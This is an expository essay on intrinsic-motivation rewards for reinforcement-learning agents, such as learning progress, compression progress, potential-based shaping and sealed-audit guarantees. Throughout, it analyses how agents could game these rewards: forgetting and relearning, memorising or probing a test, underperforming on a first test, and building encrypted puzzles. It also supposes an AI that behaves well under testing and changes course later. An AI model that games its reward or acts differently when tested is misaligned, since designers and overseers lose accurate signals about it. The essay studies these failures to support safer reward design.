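r_t = g(o_t, a_t) − ε_t

where g is the error model, o_t is the observation and a_t is the action. In a familiar corridor, both terms are low and their difference is close to zero. In front of static, both are high and the difference is again close to zero on average. The reward is positive where the latest update improved the model's predictions. It is also signed, so it can be negative. Because the errors are logarithms, halving a tiny error earns as much as halving a large one.

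Hou and colleagues use the old dynamics model's expected error as the baseline because a poor model can predict a single observation well by chance. Saving the old model and testing it against the new one on the same observation would be simpler, but chance could then distort the measured improvement. Suppose the next observation is either 3 or 7 with equal probability. The old model predicts 4 and the new one predicts 5, which is the best possible guess. If the observation is 3, the squared errors are 1 and 4, so the improvement appears to be −3. If it is 7, the errors are 9 and 4, and the improvement appears to be 5. With the old model's average error of 5 as the baseline, the improvement is 1 in both cases.

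This example leaves out the logarithms, and including them reverses the result. The average of log 1 and log 9 is log 3, which is less than log 4, so the agent receives a negative reward for a real improvement. The effect should be much weaker for images, because averaging over thousands of pixels before taking the logarithm makes the error vary less by chance. It could matter more when an observation has only a few numbers.

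### The link to information gain

Hou and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects this kind of reward to information gain, the divergence of the agent's new beliefs from its old ones. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The probability of the data D under a model with parameters θ depends only on the model's mean squared error, through log p(D | θ) = −c log MSE(θ) + a constant, where c is positive.
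- The old error is an average of log MSE over all the parameter values the agent considered possible before seeing the data.
- The new model fits the data at least as well as the average model under the agent's updated beliefs. The best-fitting model always meets this condition.

It follows that

r ≥ IG / c

where IG is the information gain. If the information gain is zero, so is the reward. The reverse also holds if different parameter values produce different errors.

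The proof bounds both terms of the reward, which equals 1/c times the new model's log-probability for the data minus the average log-probability under the old beliefs. The log of an average is never less than the average of the logs, so the old average is at most log p(D), the log-probability of the data under all the old beliefs together. The new model's log-probability is at least the average log-probability under the updated beliefs. That average minus log p(D) is the information gain, so the reward is at least 1/c times the information gain.

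A second theorem shows that the bound can fail if the agent compares the new model with one old model instead of an average. The old model might happen to fit the data better than the new one, which would make the reward negative even though the agent had gained information. The reward can't be negative if the new model is the best possible fit, as Hou and colleagues assume in practice. But if the old model happens to fit equally well, the reward would be zero despite the gain in information.

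Hou and colleagues describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, meaning that one rises with the other, but the inequality doesn't establish this. If c is 1, information gains of 1 and 2 could earn rewards of 5 and 3 without violating it. The inequality also doesn't prevent gaming, because it only sets a lower bound on the reward for what the agent learns. An upper bound would be needed to stop the agent from earning a large reward for learning very little.

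The theorem also differs from the method, because it averages over many possible models, while the error model averages the recorded errors of recent versions of one network. Hou and colleagues assume that noise follows the same bell curve everywhere. A maze with one noisy wall breaks this assumption, and they acknowledge that the analysis is difficult without it. The case for the method therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

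### How the method performed

The simplest test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, while an image of a 1 was followed by a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. With Learning Progress Monitoring, the rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. A method that subtracts estimated noise took about 400 steps to reach zero and temporarily gave higher rewards for the random images. A third method, which rewards observations unlike those in memory, continued to give higher rewards for the random images.

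Hou and colleagues next tested the methods in a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 states that an agent could visit. They ran each method ten times in three versions of the maze, with no extrinsic reward. In one version, a wall showed random pixels, and agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most states, 1,434 on average. In another, choosing to do nothing replaced the agent's view with a random photograph, and Learning Progress Monitoring again came first, with 1,340. In the version without noise, the method that rewards unfamiliar observations came first, with 1,276.1. Hou and colleagues write that Learning Progress Monitoring came first in all three versions, but the average they report for it across the three, 1,347.6, implies about 1,269 states without noise, slightly fewer than the method that rewards unfamiliar observations.

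It did noticeably worse in MountainCar, an environment where the agent controls a car with a continuous range of actions. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and receive random observations instead. The table gives the results for five of the seven methods.

| Method | What it rewards | Bins reached without noise | Bins reached with noise |
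|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | Expected old error minus current error | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Variance between several models' predictions | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Intrinsic curiosity module | Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | Error in predicting a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Noise subtraction | Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

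Learning Progress Monitoring came fifth out of seven without noise and first with it, but its lead over ensemble disagreement with noise was only 6 points. Its five runs had a reported spread of 14.6 points either way, so this lead is weak evidence. The collapse of the intrinsic curiosity module is much clearer, and is close to what the noisy television argument predicts.

Two rival methods try to separate knowledge from chance. In ensemble disagreement, several models predict the roll of the die, and the agent's reward is the variance between their predictions. They disagree at first, but with enough practice they all predict 3.5 and the reward disappears. The drawback is having to train several models. Noise subtraction needs only one network with two outputs, one for the prediction and one for the expected noise. The reward is the squared error minus the expected noise. If the noise estimate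 is 2.92, the average reward is zero, but if it is still only 2, the agent receives an average of 0.92 per roll without learning anything.

The last main test used three Atari games, each with and without random photographs. Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest score in four of the six settings. The photographs reduced its score by 3.9 per cent in Space Invaders and 4.7 per cent in UpNDown, and its score in Ms. Pac-Man rose by 0.3 per cent. The method that scored highest in Space Invaders without the photographs lost its entire score with them. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, Learning Progress Monitoring reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

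The group that designed the method ran all of these comparisons, including the tests of rival methods. The results support the narrower claim that a progress signal resists noise better than a plain error signal, and a reward for progress in skill has produced similar evidence. In *Control What You Can* (2019), Blaes, Vlastelica Pogančić and colleagues put a simulated agent in an arena with a tool, a heavy object that it could move only with the tool, an object that responded in half of all trials, and one that moved at random. The agent also had to learn to move itself, which made five tasks. The best possible average success rate was 70 per cent, because the agent could not control the random object and could control the unreliable one only half the time. After ten million steps, it could control everything controllable.

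### Where progress signals can still go wrong

A progress signal can reward noise at first. An agent that has never seen a die improves when it learns to guess the average, 3.5, and it earns a reward for that improvement. In the MNIST test, the random digits also earned reward for about 150 steps. If the average of the noise changed every day, the agent would always have something new to learn.

Even after the agent has learned all it can, the reward is zero only on average. Once the agent guesses 3.5 for the die, each roll gives a progress reward of about 2.67, 0.67 or −3.33, depending on the number. Variation this large makes slow improvement hard to detect. An agent learning something as noisy as the die would need about 10,000 attempts to distinguish a real improvement of 0.05 from luck.

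The treatment of losses matters here too. Blaes and colleagues chose tasks partly by the absolute change in success rate, so a decline counted as much as an improvement. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at something and can't get any better. If it compares its last ten attempts with the ten before, the two success rates will differ by about 18 percentage points on average. The agent would record this as progress, although larger samples would reduce it. (The next section gives a limit on what an agent can earn from pure noise.)

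Useless material can be just as learnable as useful material, a problem that a more accurate estimate would not solve. Burda and colleagues found that their curious agents outscored a random agent in 70 to 75 per cent of Atari games, depending on the features used, without ever receiving the score as a reward. In Breakout, for example, breaking bricks produces new and complicated patterns, so a curious agent collects points while seeking them. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works here because game designers arrange challenges to lead players through the game. A curious agent could do worse than a random one in games where the score had little to do with exploration or the agent explored poorly, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

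Even without static, a television could distract an agent that seeks progress by showing an endless series of card games, each with new rules that the agent could learn by watching. The agent would improve at predicting every game, and it would earn the same reward as for equal progress in learning the way to the goal. The maze has only nine rooms, so once the agent knew them all, it could earn further reward only from the television.

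## Collecting progress without lasting learning

Whether an agent can profit from forgetting something and learning it again depends on how its reward counts the loss in between. Suppose the designer tests the agent on the same fixed questions after every step, and E_t is its error after step t. Under signed progress, the total reward over T steps is

(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (E_{T−1} − E_T) = E₀ − E_T

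Each error between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. This is called a telescoping sum. The total depends only on the first and last errors, and no rise or fall in error between them can increase it.

With the other ways of counting progress, losses don't cancel gains. Suppose an agent starts with an error of 1.0 and then alternates between 0.4 and 1.0. After 100 steps it has improved 50 times and got worse 50 times, and its error is back at 1.0.

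| Rule | Reward when error falls by 0.6 | Reward when error rises by 0.6 | Total after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed progress | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Clipped progress | 0.6 | 0 | 30 |
| Absolute change | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60 |

An agent that learned the material once and remembered it would earn 0.6 under all three rules. The forgetful agent earns 50 times as much under clipped progress and 100 times as much under absolute change.

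Under signed progress on a fixed test, without discounting, an agent can maximise its total reward only by making its final error as low as possible, because the starting error is already fixed. A single outcome reward at the end for low final error would therefore have the same best policy. The difference is that signed progress gives the agent earlier feedback on which actions worked.

Losses cancel gains only if the designer counts every loss. If the agent is tested only during lessons and forgets between them, signed progress gives as much reward as clipped progress, because the losses aren't measured. The total reward also rises with the starting error, so an agent that could deliberately do badly on the first test would benefit from doing so.

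### The bicycle that went in circles

Clipped progress rewards caused problems long before anyone applied them to knowledge. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal. At first, the agent gained reward whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it turned back. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

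Klassen (2016) quotes this result and reduces it to a simple example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides named after the paper they discuss. A bicycle moves along a row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the last move to the goal, which gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. Moving forward now gives 2 and moving back gives −1, so each round trip gives a total of 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can collect more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

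The designer can fix this by giving each position a number, called its potential, that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, and rewarding the change in potential. Moving back then reduces the reward by an extra 3, so a round trip again has a net reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

### What discounting changes

Most agents discount later rewards, and then the sum no longer telescopes completely. Let P(t) be the agent's knowledge at time t, for example the negative of its error on a fixed test. For an agent that runs for ever, the discounted total of signed progress is

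Σ γ^t [P(t+1) − P(t)] = −P(0) + (1 − γ)[P(1) + γP(2) + γ²P(3) + …]

To see why, take P(3). It is added in the third reward, which has a weight of γ², and subtracted in the fourth, which has a weight of γ³, so it contributes γ²(1 − γ)P(3) to the total. The other terms work the same way. The weights on later knowledge add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the agent's later knowledge, with the near future weighted most, minus what it knew at the start.

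Forgetting something in order to relearn it still reduces the agent's total discounted reward. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent's error is 0.4, letting the error rise to 1.0 gives a reward of −0.6 now. Bringing it back down to 0.4 one step later gives a reward of 0.6, which is discounted to 0.54, so the agent loses 0.06 overall.

But discounting does reward learning that doesn't last. An agent that immediately lowers its error by 0.6 and forgets everything twenty steps later earns about 0.53, while without discounting it would earn nothing. A slower method that takes twenty steps to work but produces permanent knowledge earns only about 0.07, although a farsighted agent would choose it.

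A small change to the formula removes even this incentive. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied added rewards of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, s′ is the next state and Φ (phi) is any potential function. They proved that adding such a reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. If P takes the place of Φ, the discounted sum of the added rewards is −P(0), whatever the agent does. Klassen points out that the result also protects policies that are nearly optimal.

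Ordinary signed progress equals F plus (1 − γ)P(t+1), where P is the potential. F doesn't change which policy is optimal, but the other term gives the agent a small reward at every step for what it knows. At γ = 0.9, this reward is a tenth of P(t+1), which can be enough to draw the agent away from its extrinsic task.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that the potential-based form is necessary, in the sense that any other added reward may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards not based on a potential.

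The neutral version can't replace the extrinsic reward, because an agent that received only the neutral version would have no reason to prefer learning to sitting still. According to Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a learner that receives the shaping reward makes the same updates as one whose initial value estimates come from the potential. The shaping reward thus works like a good first guess. Klassen notes that the ideal potential for a state is the best return the agent can get from there. Knowledge is a useful potential only if knowing more makes later success more likely.

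Without discounting, ordinary progress and shaping have the same formula, although one rewards final knowledge and the other is supposed to be neutral. They differ in how a run ends. The theorem for the undiscounted case assumes that every run ends in the same state, which has a fixed potential, but an agent's final knowledge depends on what it has done. To make the reward neutral, the designer has to reset the potential at the end of the run, which subtracts whatever reward the agent received for learning.

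### Paying the reward back

Another difficulty is that intrinsic rewards usually depend on the agent's training history as well as the state of the environment. Grant Forbes and colleagues (2024) extend the theorem to such rewards in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. Their method gives the intrinsic reward as usual until the last step of an episode, when it subtracts the total given so far, adjusted for discounting.

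Suppose an episode has four steps, γ is 0.9, and the agent earns an intrinsic reward of 1 on each of the first three. The discounted sum of these rewards is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. On the last step, the agent receives about −3.72, which is −2.71 after discounting. The discounted intrinsic rewards add up to zero, so they can't make a bad policy better than a good one.

The proof requires that the intrinsic reward at each step not depend on the agent's future actions. Prediction error and random network distillation meet this condition, but empowerment, a reward for how much influence the agent's actions have over its future, does not. Forbes and colleagues note that an earlier method for converting arbitrary rewards turned out not to preserve the optimal policy in general.

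Subtracting all the accumulated intrinsic reward on the last step may at first lead the agent to rate the places it reaches late in an episode as bad, even if one of them is the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, which subtracts the average intrinsic reward from each reward so that the rewards average about zero throughout.

They tested both versions in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent earned intrinsic reward for visiting states it had rarely visited in the same episode. In the setting where this reward most often changed the best policy, agents using the normalised version learned the task in about 1.3 million steps, versus 6.1 million with the ordinary intrinsic reward. Their final routes averaged 51 steps instead of 62. Agents with no intrinsic reward never learned the task,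 and neither did agents using the version without normalisation.

The method helped less where the intrinsic reward seldom changed the best policy. In those cases, agents with the ordinary intrinsic reward learned fastest, and agents with no intrinsic reward eventually found the shortest routes. In a second environment, where the agent had to walk along the edge of a cliff, random network distillation distracted the agent so much that it never reached the goal. An agent with the normalised version did as well as one with no intrinsic reward. None of the agents learned a stable policy when the cliff was much longer.

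*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) restates that the guarantee concerns only optimal policies. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) likewise claims protection only for an agent "that has converged to an optimal policy". An agent that is still learning may chase intrinsic rewards before it discovers that later deductions cancel them. Forbes and colleagues rely on this delay, because the rewards could not guide an agent that immediately recognised them as worthless. The method suits a designer who wants success at an extrinsic task, but it does not help one who wants the knowledge itself, since the agent earns no net reward for acquiring it.

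### A guarantee for a sealed test

Such a designer would have to reward progress openly and make sure the measured progress was real. In a June preprint, *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) use the telescoping sum to work out when this is possible. Their sealed audit is a test that the agent can learn about only through the scores the designer releases. They define compression progress as the fall in prediction error on this test. This measure leaves out the length of the model, so it is closer to learning progress than to Schmidhuber's formula.

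They define a reward's false-positive budget as the most by which the total reward can exceed the true improvement, however long the agent runs. Their first theorem covers a perfect test, which measures the error over every question the designer might ask. With such a test, signed progress has a budget of zero, and the total reward can never exceed the starting error minus the lowest possible error.

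A real test has only a limited number of questions. Let Δ (delta) be the largest gap between the error on those questions and the true error, for any model the agent could become. The second theorem is

total reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

The intermediate scores cancel when progress is added up, so only inaccuracies in the first and last scores affect the total. The starting error can look at most Δ too high and the final error at most Δ too low, so the total can overstate progress by at most 2Δ, whether after ten steps or ten million.

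Whether this is useful depends on the size of Δ. If the agent can become any of N models, the error always lies between 0 and R, and the test has n questions drawn at random, then with probability at least 1 − δ

Δ ≤ R √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

Mittal and Gupta used natural logarithms and treated any probability below 1 per cent as 1 per cent, so R was about 4.6 in their experiments. For 1,000 possible models, 512 questions and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives a Δ of about 0.47 and a budget of about 0.94. This budget is a fifth of the largest possible error, and halving it takes four times as many questions. In their experiments, the gap shrank at close to the predicted rate, and the formula overstated its size. But a neural network can become far more than 1,000 different models, and the formula gives no guarantee if the network is large enough to memorise the test.

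The third theorem limits what an agent can earn from noise. The lowest possible average error on a random source is the source's entropy. Each pixel of the static in the earlier table has an entropy of 8 bits, so an agent that starts with an error of 9 bits per pixel can earn at most 1 bit per pixel, however long it watches. An agent that starts with worse beliefs about the static can earn more, but still only a fixed amount.

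Mittal and Gupta checked the core of these proofs with Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. The proofs are short, and the telescoping sum is simple arithmetic. It is harder to tell whether a real reward meets the proofs' conditions, and Mittal and Gupta describe several ways it may not.

### How the guarantee fails

Clipping negative rewards to zero stops losses from cancelling gains. In one experiment, Mittal and Gupta moved a model back and forth between two states. Signed progress totaled −0.07, so the model ended slightly worse than it began, but clipped progress totaled 1.42.

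The guarantee also fails if the agent is scored on data it has chosen. The pupil with the prime numbers could improve at her own exercises every day while getting worse at the fractions in the test. The rewards no longer all measure changes in the same error, so their sum doesn't telescope, even if the reward is signed. In the experiment, progress on the agent's own data was 29 to 30, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 on the sealed test. When the agent's data selection was most biased, progress on the sealed test was slightly negative.

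The ratio of about 40 to 1 shows that one score can be a poor substitute for the other, but it doesn't measure cheating, because some of the extra progress may have been real learning about things the test left out. Schmidhuber's formula also falls outside the theorem, because the history it uses grows at every step and depends on the agent's actions.

An agent can also game a fixed test by memorising it. Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a test of 24 questions. It appeared to improve by 2.39, but its error on fresh questions rose by 1.50.

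The agent may not need to see the questions. In another experiment, an attacker proposed changes to a model and saw only the resulting test scores. With 200 test questions and up to 8,000 queries, the apparent improvement exceeded the real one by 3.24. The threshold was 1.64, and the attacker passed it in all 20 runs. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that Δ holds for every model the attacker can reach.

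Mittal and Gupta tried four defences:

- Scoring each proposal on a fresh sample of questions reduced the excess to 1.37.
- Rounding the scores reduced it to zero.
- The Ladder, a method that releases a new score only for a clear improvement, also reduced it to zero.
- Releasing only one score had the same effect.

Adding questions to the test also helped. The attacker won every run on tests of up to 800 questions and none on tests of 3,200 or more. An agent that could alter the test itself would not need any of this effort, and a later section covers that case.

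An improvement on a sealed test can also be real but different from what the designer wanted. Mittal and Gupta changed how confident a model was in all its predictions without changing which answer it ranked first, so its prediction error changed but its accuracy didn't. A forecaster who is right 70 per cent of the time but claims to be 99 per cent sure would improve by becoming less confident. But if the designer wants more correct answers, the agent can earn a reward for progress without providing them.

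### How well signed progress worked

The main experiment compared rewards for choosing among 24 families of learnable grid puzzles and 8 families of random ones. A scheduler used the reward to decide which family to train on next, and Mittal and Gupta changed only that reward. The table shows averages over 20 runs. Accuracy is measured on the grid cells that mattered to the puzzle, and the last row shows a scheduler that knew in advance which families were learnable.

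| What guided the training | Accuracy | Share of training spent on random puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Signed progress on the sealed test | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Uniform sampling | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| Intrinsic curiosity module | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |
| Learnable puzzles only | 0.391 | 0% |

Signed progress beat uniform sampling by only 0.011 in accuracy. There was little room to do better, since knowing which puzzles were learnable added only another 0.004. The result for prediction error is much clearer, because it spent half its training on noise. Mittal and Gupta concede that the lead in accuracy is narrow, and they consider it a more robust advantage that signed progress spent less of its training on random puzzles. But the intrinsic curiosity module spent even less on them, though it was less accurate.

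The preprint's tasks are small and synthetic, and it doesn't show that a large system could be kept from learning its test over months of training. The theorem also doesn't specify what a designer should put in the test. Mittal and Gupta say their guarantee doesn't establish that the test covers everything that matters or that the agent is safe.

Fixing the test in advance also has a drawback. Designers often want a curious agent because they don't know what is worth learning. If the agent discovers something important that the test doesn't cover, it gets no reward for the discovery, and it loses reward if the new knowledge displaces something on the test. If the reward were based on the agent's own data, the agent would get credit for the discovery, but also for learning trivial material. The sealed test is therefore most useful when the designer already knows roughly what the agent should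 learn.

### Choosing tasks by absolute progress

The alternating agent collected the most reward under absolute change, yet several successful systems use it. One is CURIOUS (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018), designed for a simulated robot arm with two cubes on a table. The arm learns four kinds of task: reaching for a point, pushing a cube, picking up and placing a cube, and stacking one cube on the other.

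In about a tenth of its episodes, the agent tests itself and records whether it succeeded. It works out its competence progress on each kind of task, LP, by comparing the latest self-tests with an equal number of earlier ones. It then chooses what to practise with the probability

p_i = ε/N + (1 − ε) |LP_i| / Σ_j |LP_j|

where N is the number of kinds of task and ε (epsilon) is the share of choices left to chance. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the agent's progress on the four kinds is 0.3, −0.1, 0 and 0. It practises them 65, 25, 5 and 5 per cent of the time. With clipped progress, the task it was getting worse at would receive only 5 per cent.

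The extra practice is the reason for using absolute values. A neural network that trains on one task can lose its skill at another, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In one run, the arm became less successful at picking up and placing a cube after about 80,000 episodes. Its absolute progress on that task rose, and the agent went back to practising it.

In a controlled test, Colas and colleagues also shifted the perceived position of one cube partway through training. The agent that chose its tasks by progress regained 95 per cent of its earlier performance after 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for an agent that chose at random. This supports choosing by progress over choosing at random, but the test didn't compare absolute progress with clipped progress.

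Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, give the same reason for using absolute progress in ALP-GMM. Here a teacher program chooses obstacle courses for a simulated walker. After each course, it finds the most similar earlier course and calculates

ALP = |r_new − r_old|

where r_new and r_old are the walker's total rewards on the two courses. The teacher groups recent courses by their settings and absolute progress, and it usually draws the next course from a group with high progress. One course in five is random. With a short-legged walker, for which most courses were impossible, ALP-GMM led to mastery of 14.9 per cent of the test courses. This was significantly better than choosing courses at random, but a curriculum designed by hand reached more than 20 per cent.

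Neither system rewards the learner for forgetting. The robot arm's policy receives 0 when it meets its current goal and −1 when it doesn't, and the walker earns reward mainly by moving forward. Absolute progress affects only which task comes next. The task chooser favours skills that are changing, but it responds to recent results and doesn't plan ahead. If absolute progress were the reward for the arm's movements, the policy could earn reward by failing on purpose and then recovering. A task chooser trained to maximise absolute progress over a long period might also learn to neglect each skill in turn, earning reward both as the skill declined and as it recovered.

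These systems are more exposed to chance. Portelas and colleagues generate a new course each time, even from the same settings, so the walker may score differently just because one course was easier, and the teacher counts that difference as progress. *Control What You Can* has the same weakness, as described earlier.

Clipped progress, which counts only improvements, can be worse for choosing tasks than a measure that also counts losses. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) describes an agent that learned to obtain items in Minecraft, a building game. When the task chooser used clipped progress, the number of items the agent could obtain repeatedly fell sharply and then recovered. The task chooser gave the agent no extra practice while it was forgetting how to get items from underground. It detected progress on those items again only after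 1,000 to 2,000 training updates, and the agent then relearned them. No part of the system was trying to collect reward by forgetting. A version that also counted losses returned to neglected items straight away and prevented the cycles.

Designers still use absolute progress in this way, for example in *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023). It signals which skills need attention, because a skill that is getting worse needs it as much as one that is improving. But rewarding the agent for absolute progress would be a mistake. Mittal and Gupta likewise separate the reward from the scheduler that acts on it, and they warn that a scheduler given a hackable reward will optimise the hack more efficiently.

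## Puzzles an agent makes for itself

Subtracting reward for lost progress stops an agent from gaining by forgetting and relearning, but it doesn't stop the agent from creating new things to learn. Schmidhuber's compression progress rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of everything it has observed, and the agent's actions affect what it observes. It could therefore produce data that look random and later earn reward by learning the hidden rule that makes them simple. How much this matters depends on whether the theory is meant to describe human curiosity or to give an AI its goal.

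### The exchange at the Singularity Summit

Schmidhuber presented the theory in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to live coverage in The New Atlantis (2009), he applied the theory to music, jokes and caricatures, and said that the number of bits saved matters less than how that number changes as the learner improves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, questioned Schmidhuber afterwards. He described the exchange in a 2016 lecture at Stanford, and the transcript appears in *AI Alignment*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. In his account, Schmidhuber had proposed "increasing the compression of environmental data" as the only goal an advanced AI would need, because both science and art serve it. Yudkowsky answered that a device that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and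 then reveals the key would serve that goal far better. Once the agent has the key, a long stream that looked random turns out to be all 1s.

The New Atlantis mentions neither this exchange nor any proposal about the goals of AI, so the claim that Schmidhuber offered compression as a complete goal rests on Yudkowsky's memory. Whatever Schmidhuber said that day, the objection applies to any agent whose main reward is compression progress.

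### Why encryption would earn so much

The objection holds only if encryption devices are easy to make, each new key brings more reward, the devices bring more reward than science does, and the agent can find this out.

Making such a puzzle takes little computation. An ordinary laptop can encrypt a billion bits with a 256-bit key in less than a second. An agent that can't break the cipher has to store all billion bits. Once it has the key, it can instead store the key, the encryption program and an instruction to encrypt a billion 1s, which saves nearly a billion bits. The device has to choose the key at random and hide it for a while. If the agent chose the key, the key would already be in its records, which include its own actions.

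New keys also stay rewarding. The agent soon learns that the device always encrypts 1s, but it can't use this to shorten the next stream until it has the next key. In Schmidhuber's theory an agent gets bored when it stops making progress, but here it keeps making progress. The forecasting rule from Herrmann and Schmidhuber, which favours whatever gave the most recent progress, wouldn't prevent this either, because if the agent treated the device's whole output as one object, it would always have made recent progress on it.

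The comparison with science takes some arithmetic. If the agent starts with an empty record, its rewards add up to

total reward = cost of all observations on arrival − final length of the record

Each observation adds some bits to the record when it arrives, and the agent earns reward for any bits it later removes. An observation never has to add more bits than it contains, because the agent can copy it as is. An agent whose senses take in a million bits a second can therefore earn at most a million bits of reward a second on average.

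The encryption device comes close to this limit because the agent at first can't compress the device's output at all, and later can compress almost all of it away. Ordinary observations fall short. In a film of an apple falling from a tree, the agent can already predict much of the background, so those bits take little storage from the start, while the random flicker of the leaves can never be compressed. Newton's law removes some of the rest, but the agent can discover it only once. Yudkowsky said that encryption "really maxes out" the goal, and this seems nearly true for an agent limited by its senses. The device also reveals its key within seconds, while a scientific discovery may take years, so discounting future rewards makes the device even more attractive.

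The last assumption is the weakest for existing agents. An agent can exploit the device only if it can build or find one and its compressor can use a key. The curious agents in the maze experiments predicted images with neural networks, which would not learn to decrypt a stream merely because a key appeared on the screen. These agents would be more vulnerable to easier material, such as the endless card games on the television.

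Yudkowsky was concerned with more capable systems. An AI might do useful science while science is the best source of compression it knows, then change course once it can consider more options. Its good behaviour during testing would not reveal this risk, because the tests would cover only the earlier stage.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe self-improving systems that alternate between learning from data and generating new data or tasks to learn from. The designers of such a system need a rule for choosing material that is both new to the system and learnable. An encrypted stream followed by its key is both, so a system already designed to make its own puzzles would be closer to making this kind.

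### A thousand-bit seed

Steve Rayhawk proposed a similar case in 2009, and *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) analysed it in more detail. The case uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that looks random. The agent sees 2ⁿ bits generated from a seed of n bits. It finds no pattern, so it stores the whole sequence. It then gets access to the seed and stores that instead, together with the generator's code. This saves about 2ⁿ − n bits, and the saving grows without limit as the seed gets longer. Looks remarks that most people would find this kind of progress very uninteresting.

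How many bits the agent saves depends on how it measures a description. The table gives approximate values in bits for n = 1,000, leaving out the generator's code, which has a fixed length.

| How the agent measures cost | Before it has the seed | With the seed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only, too little computing power to search for the seed | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 | Nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Length only, unlimited free computing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
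| Length plus logarithm of running time, as Looks calculates it | 1,010 | 1,000 | 10 |

If computing time isn't counted, the agent doesn't need to be given the seed. It can store roughly the first 1,000 bits of the sequence and a short program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces those bits, then use that seed to generate the rest. Learning the seed saves no space, because the seed is as long as the bits it replaces.

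The third row penalizes running time, as the Speed Prior does. Looks calculates that testing every seed takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, the logarithm of which is n + log n, or about 1,010. He uses that as the penalty before the agent learns the seed and about n as the penalty afterwards, since writing out the sequence still takes about 2ⁿ steps. The reduction is only log n, or about 10 bits. The agent also has to store about 1,000 bits both before and after, first for the opening of the sequence and then for the seed, but the row omits these because they cancel out.

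Both of the small savings depend on the agent searching for the seed, which no real agent could do, because a 1,000-bit seed has more than 10³⁰⁰ possible values. A real agent couldn't take in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits either, but the same seed could produce a sequence of a billion bits, and learning the seed would then save nearly the whole billion. Looks points out that the theory was meant for agents too limited to make such a search. An agent with unlimited computing power would already have found the regularities in its record and would have almost no progress left to make. Compression progress depends on a gap between the description an agent has and a shorter one it could have. An agent can create such a gap deliberately by encrypting data, and it would be immune only if it could break the cipher.

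### Three replies

Looks suggests giving different kinds of data different weights, so that the reward is a weighted sum of the bits saved on each kind. Pseudorandom sequences have a weight of zero, while books and images of human faces have positive weights. He believes that human curiosity works this way, since people are especially interested in faces and in each other. He also believes that even music and mathematics are rooted in bodily experience.

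Looks admits that weighted compression progress is less elegant than the original, and that saving bits has no value in itself, so the designer has to decide which data matter. Avoiding such decisions was much of the point of a single simple goal. The agent may also find a way round the weights. If pictures of faces have a high weight, it can build a device that shows faces in an order set by a cipher, then reveals the key. Yudkowsky expects AIs to get round most such patches. In one of his examples, programmers forbid a smile-maximising AI from giving people heroin, so it makes their brains produce more of their own opiates instead.

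The weights could also exclude something important. In 1964 the astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson couldn't get rid of a faint hiss in their radio antenna, which turned out to come from radiation left over from the early universe. An agent would have had no reason to investigate the hiss if its designer had given noise a weight of zero.

A language model could set the weights instead. Herrmann and Schmidhuber discuss OMNI, a framework in which a language model judges what is worth learning next, based on what it has learned from human writing about what people find interesting. Such a model would probably reject a billion encrypted 1s. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that the approach works in practice, but they doubt that the model can tell promising directions from dead ends in fields people have not yet explored. They also point out that what helps a person make progress may not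 help a machine that knows different things and learns differently.

Another reply is to score the agent only on data fixed in advance, as in the sealed test. The device's output then doesn't count toward the score, so the agent gains nothing by building the device. But this approach gives up on rewarding the agent for whatever it discovers, and it limits the total reward. Once the agent has learned all it can about the fixed data, it has no reason to prefer one action to another, which makes this a strange final goal for an AI that is supposed to be curious.

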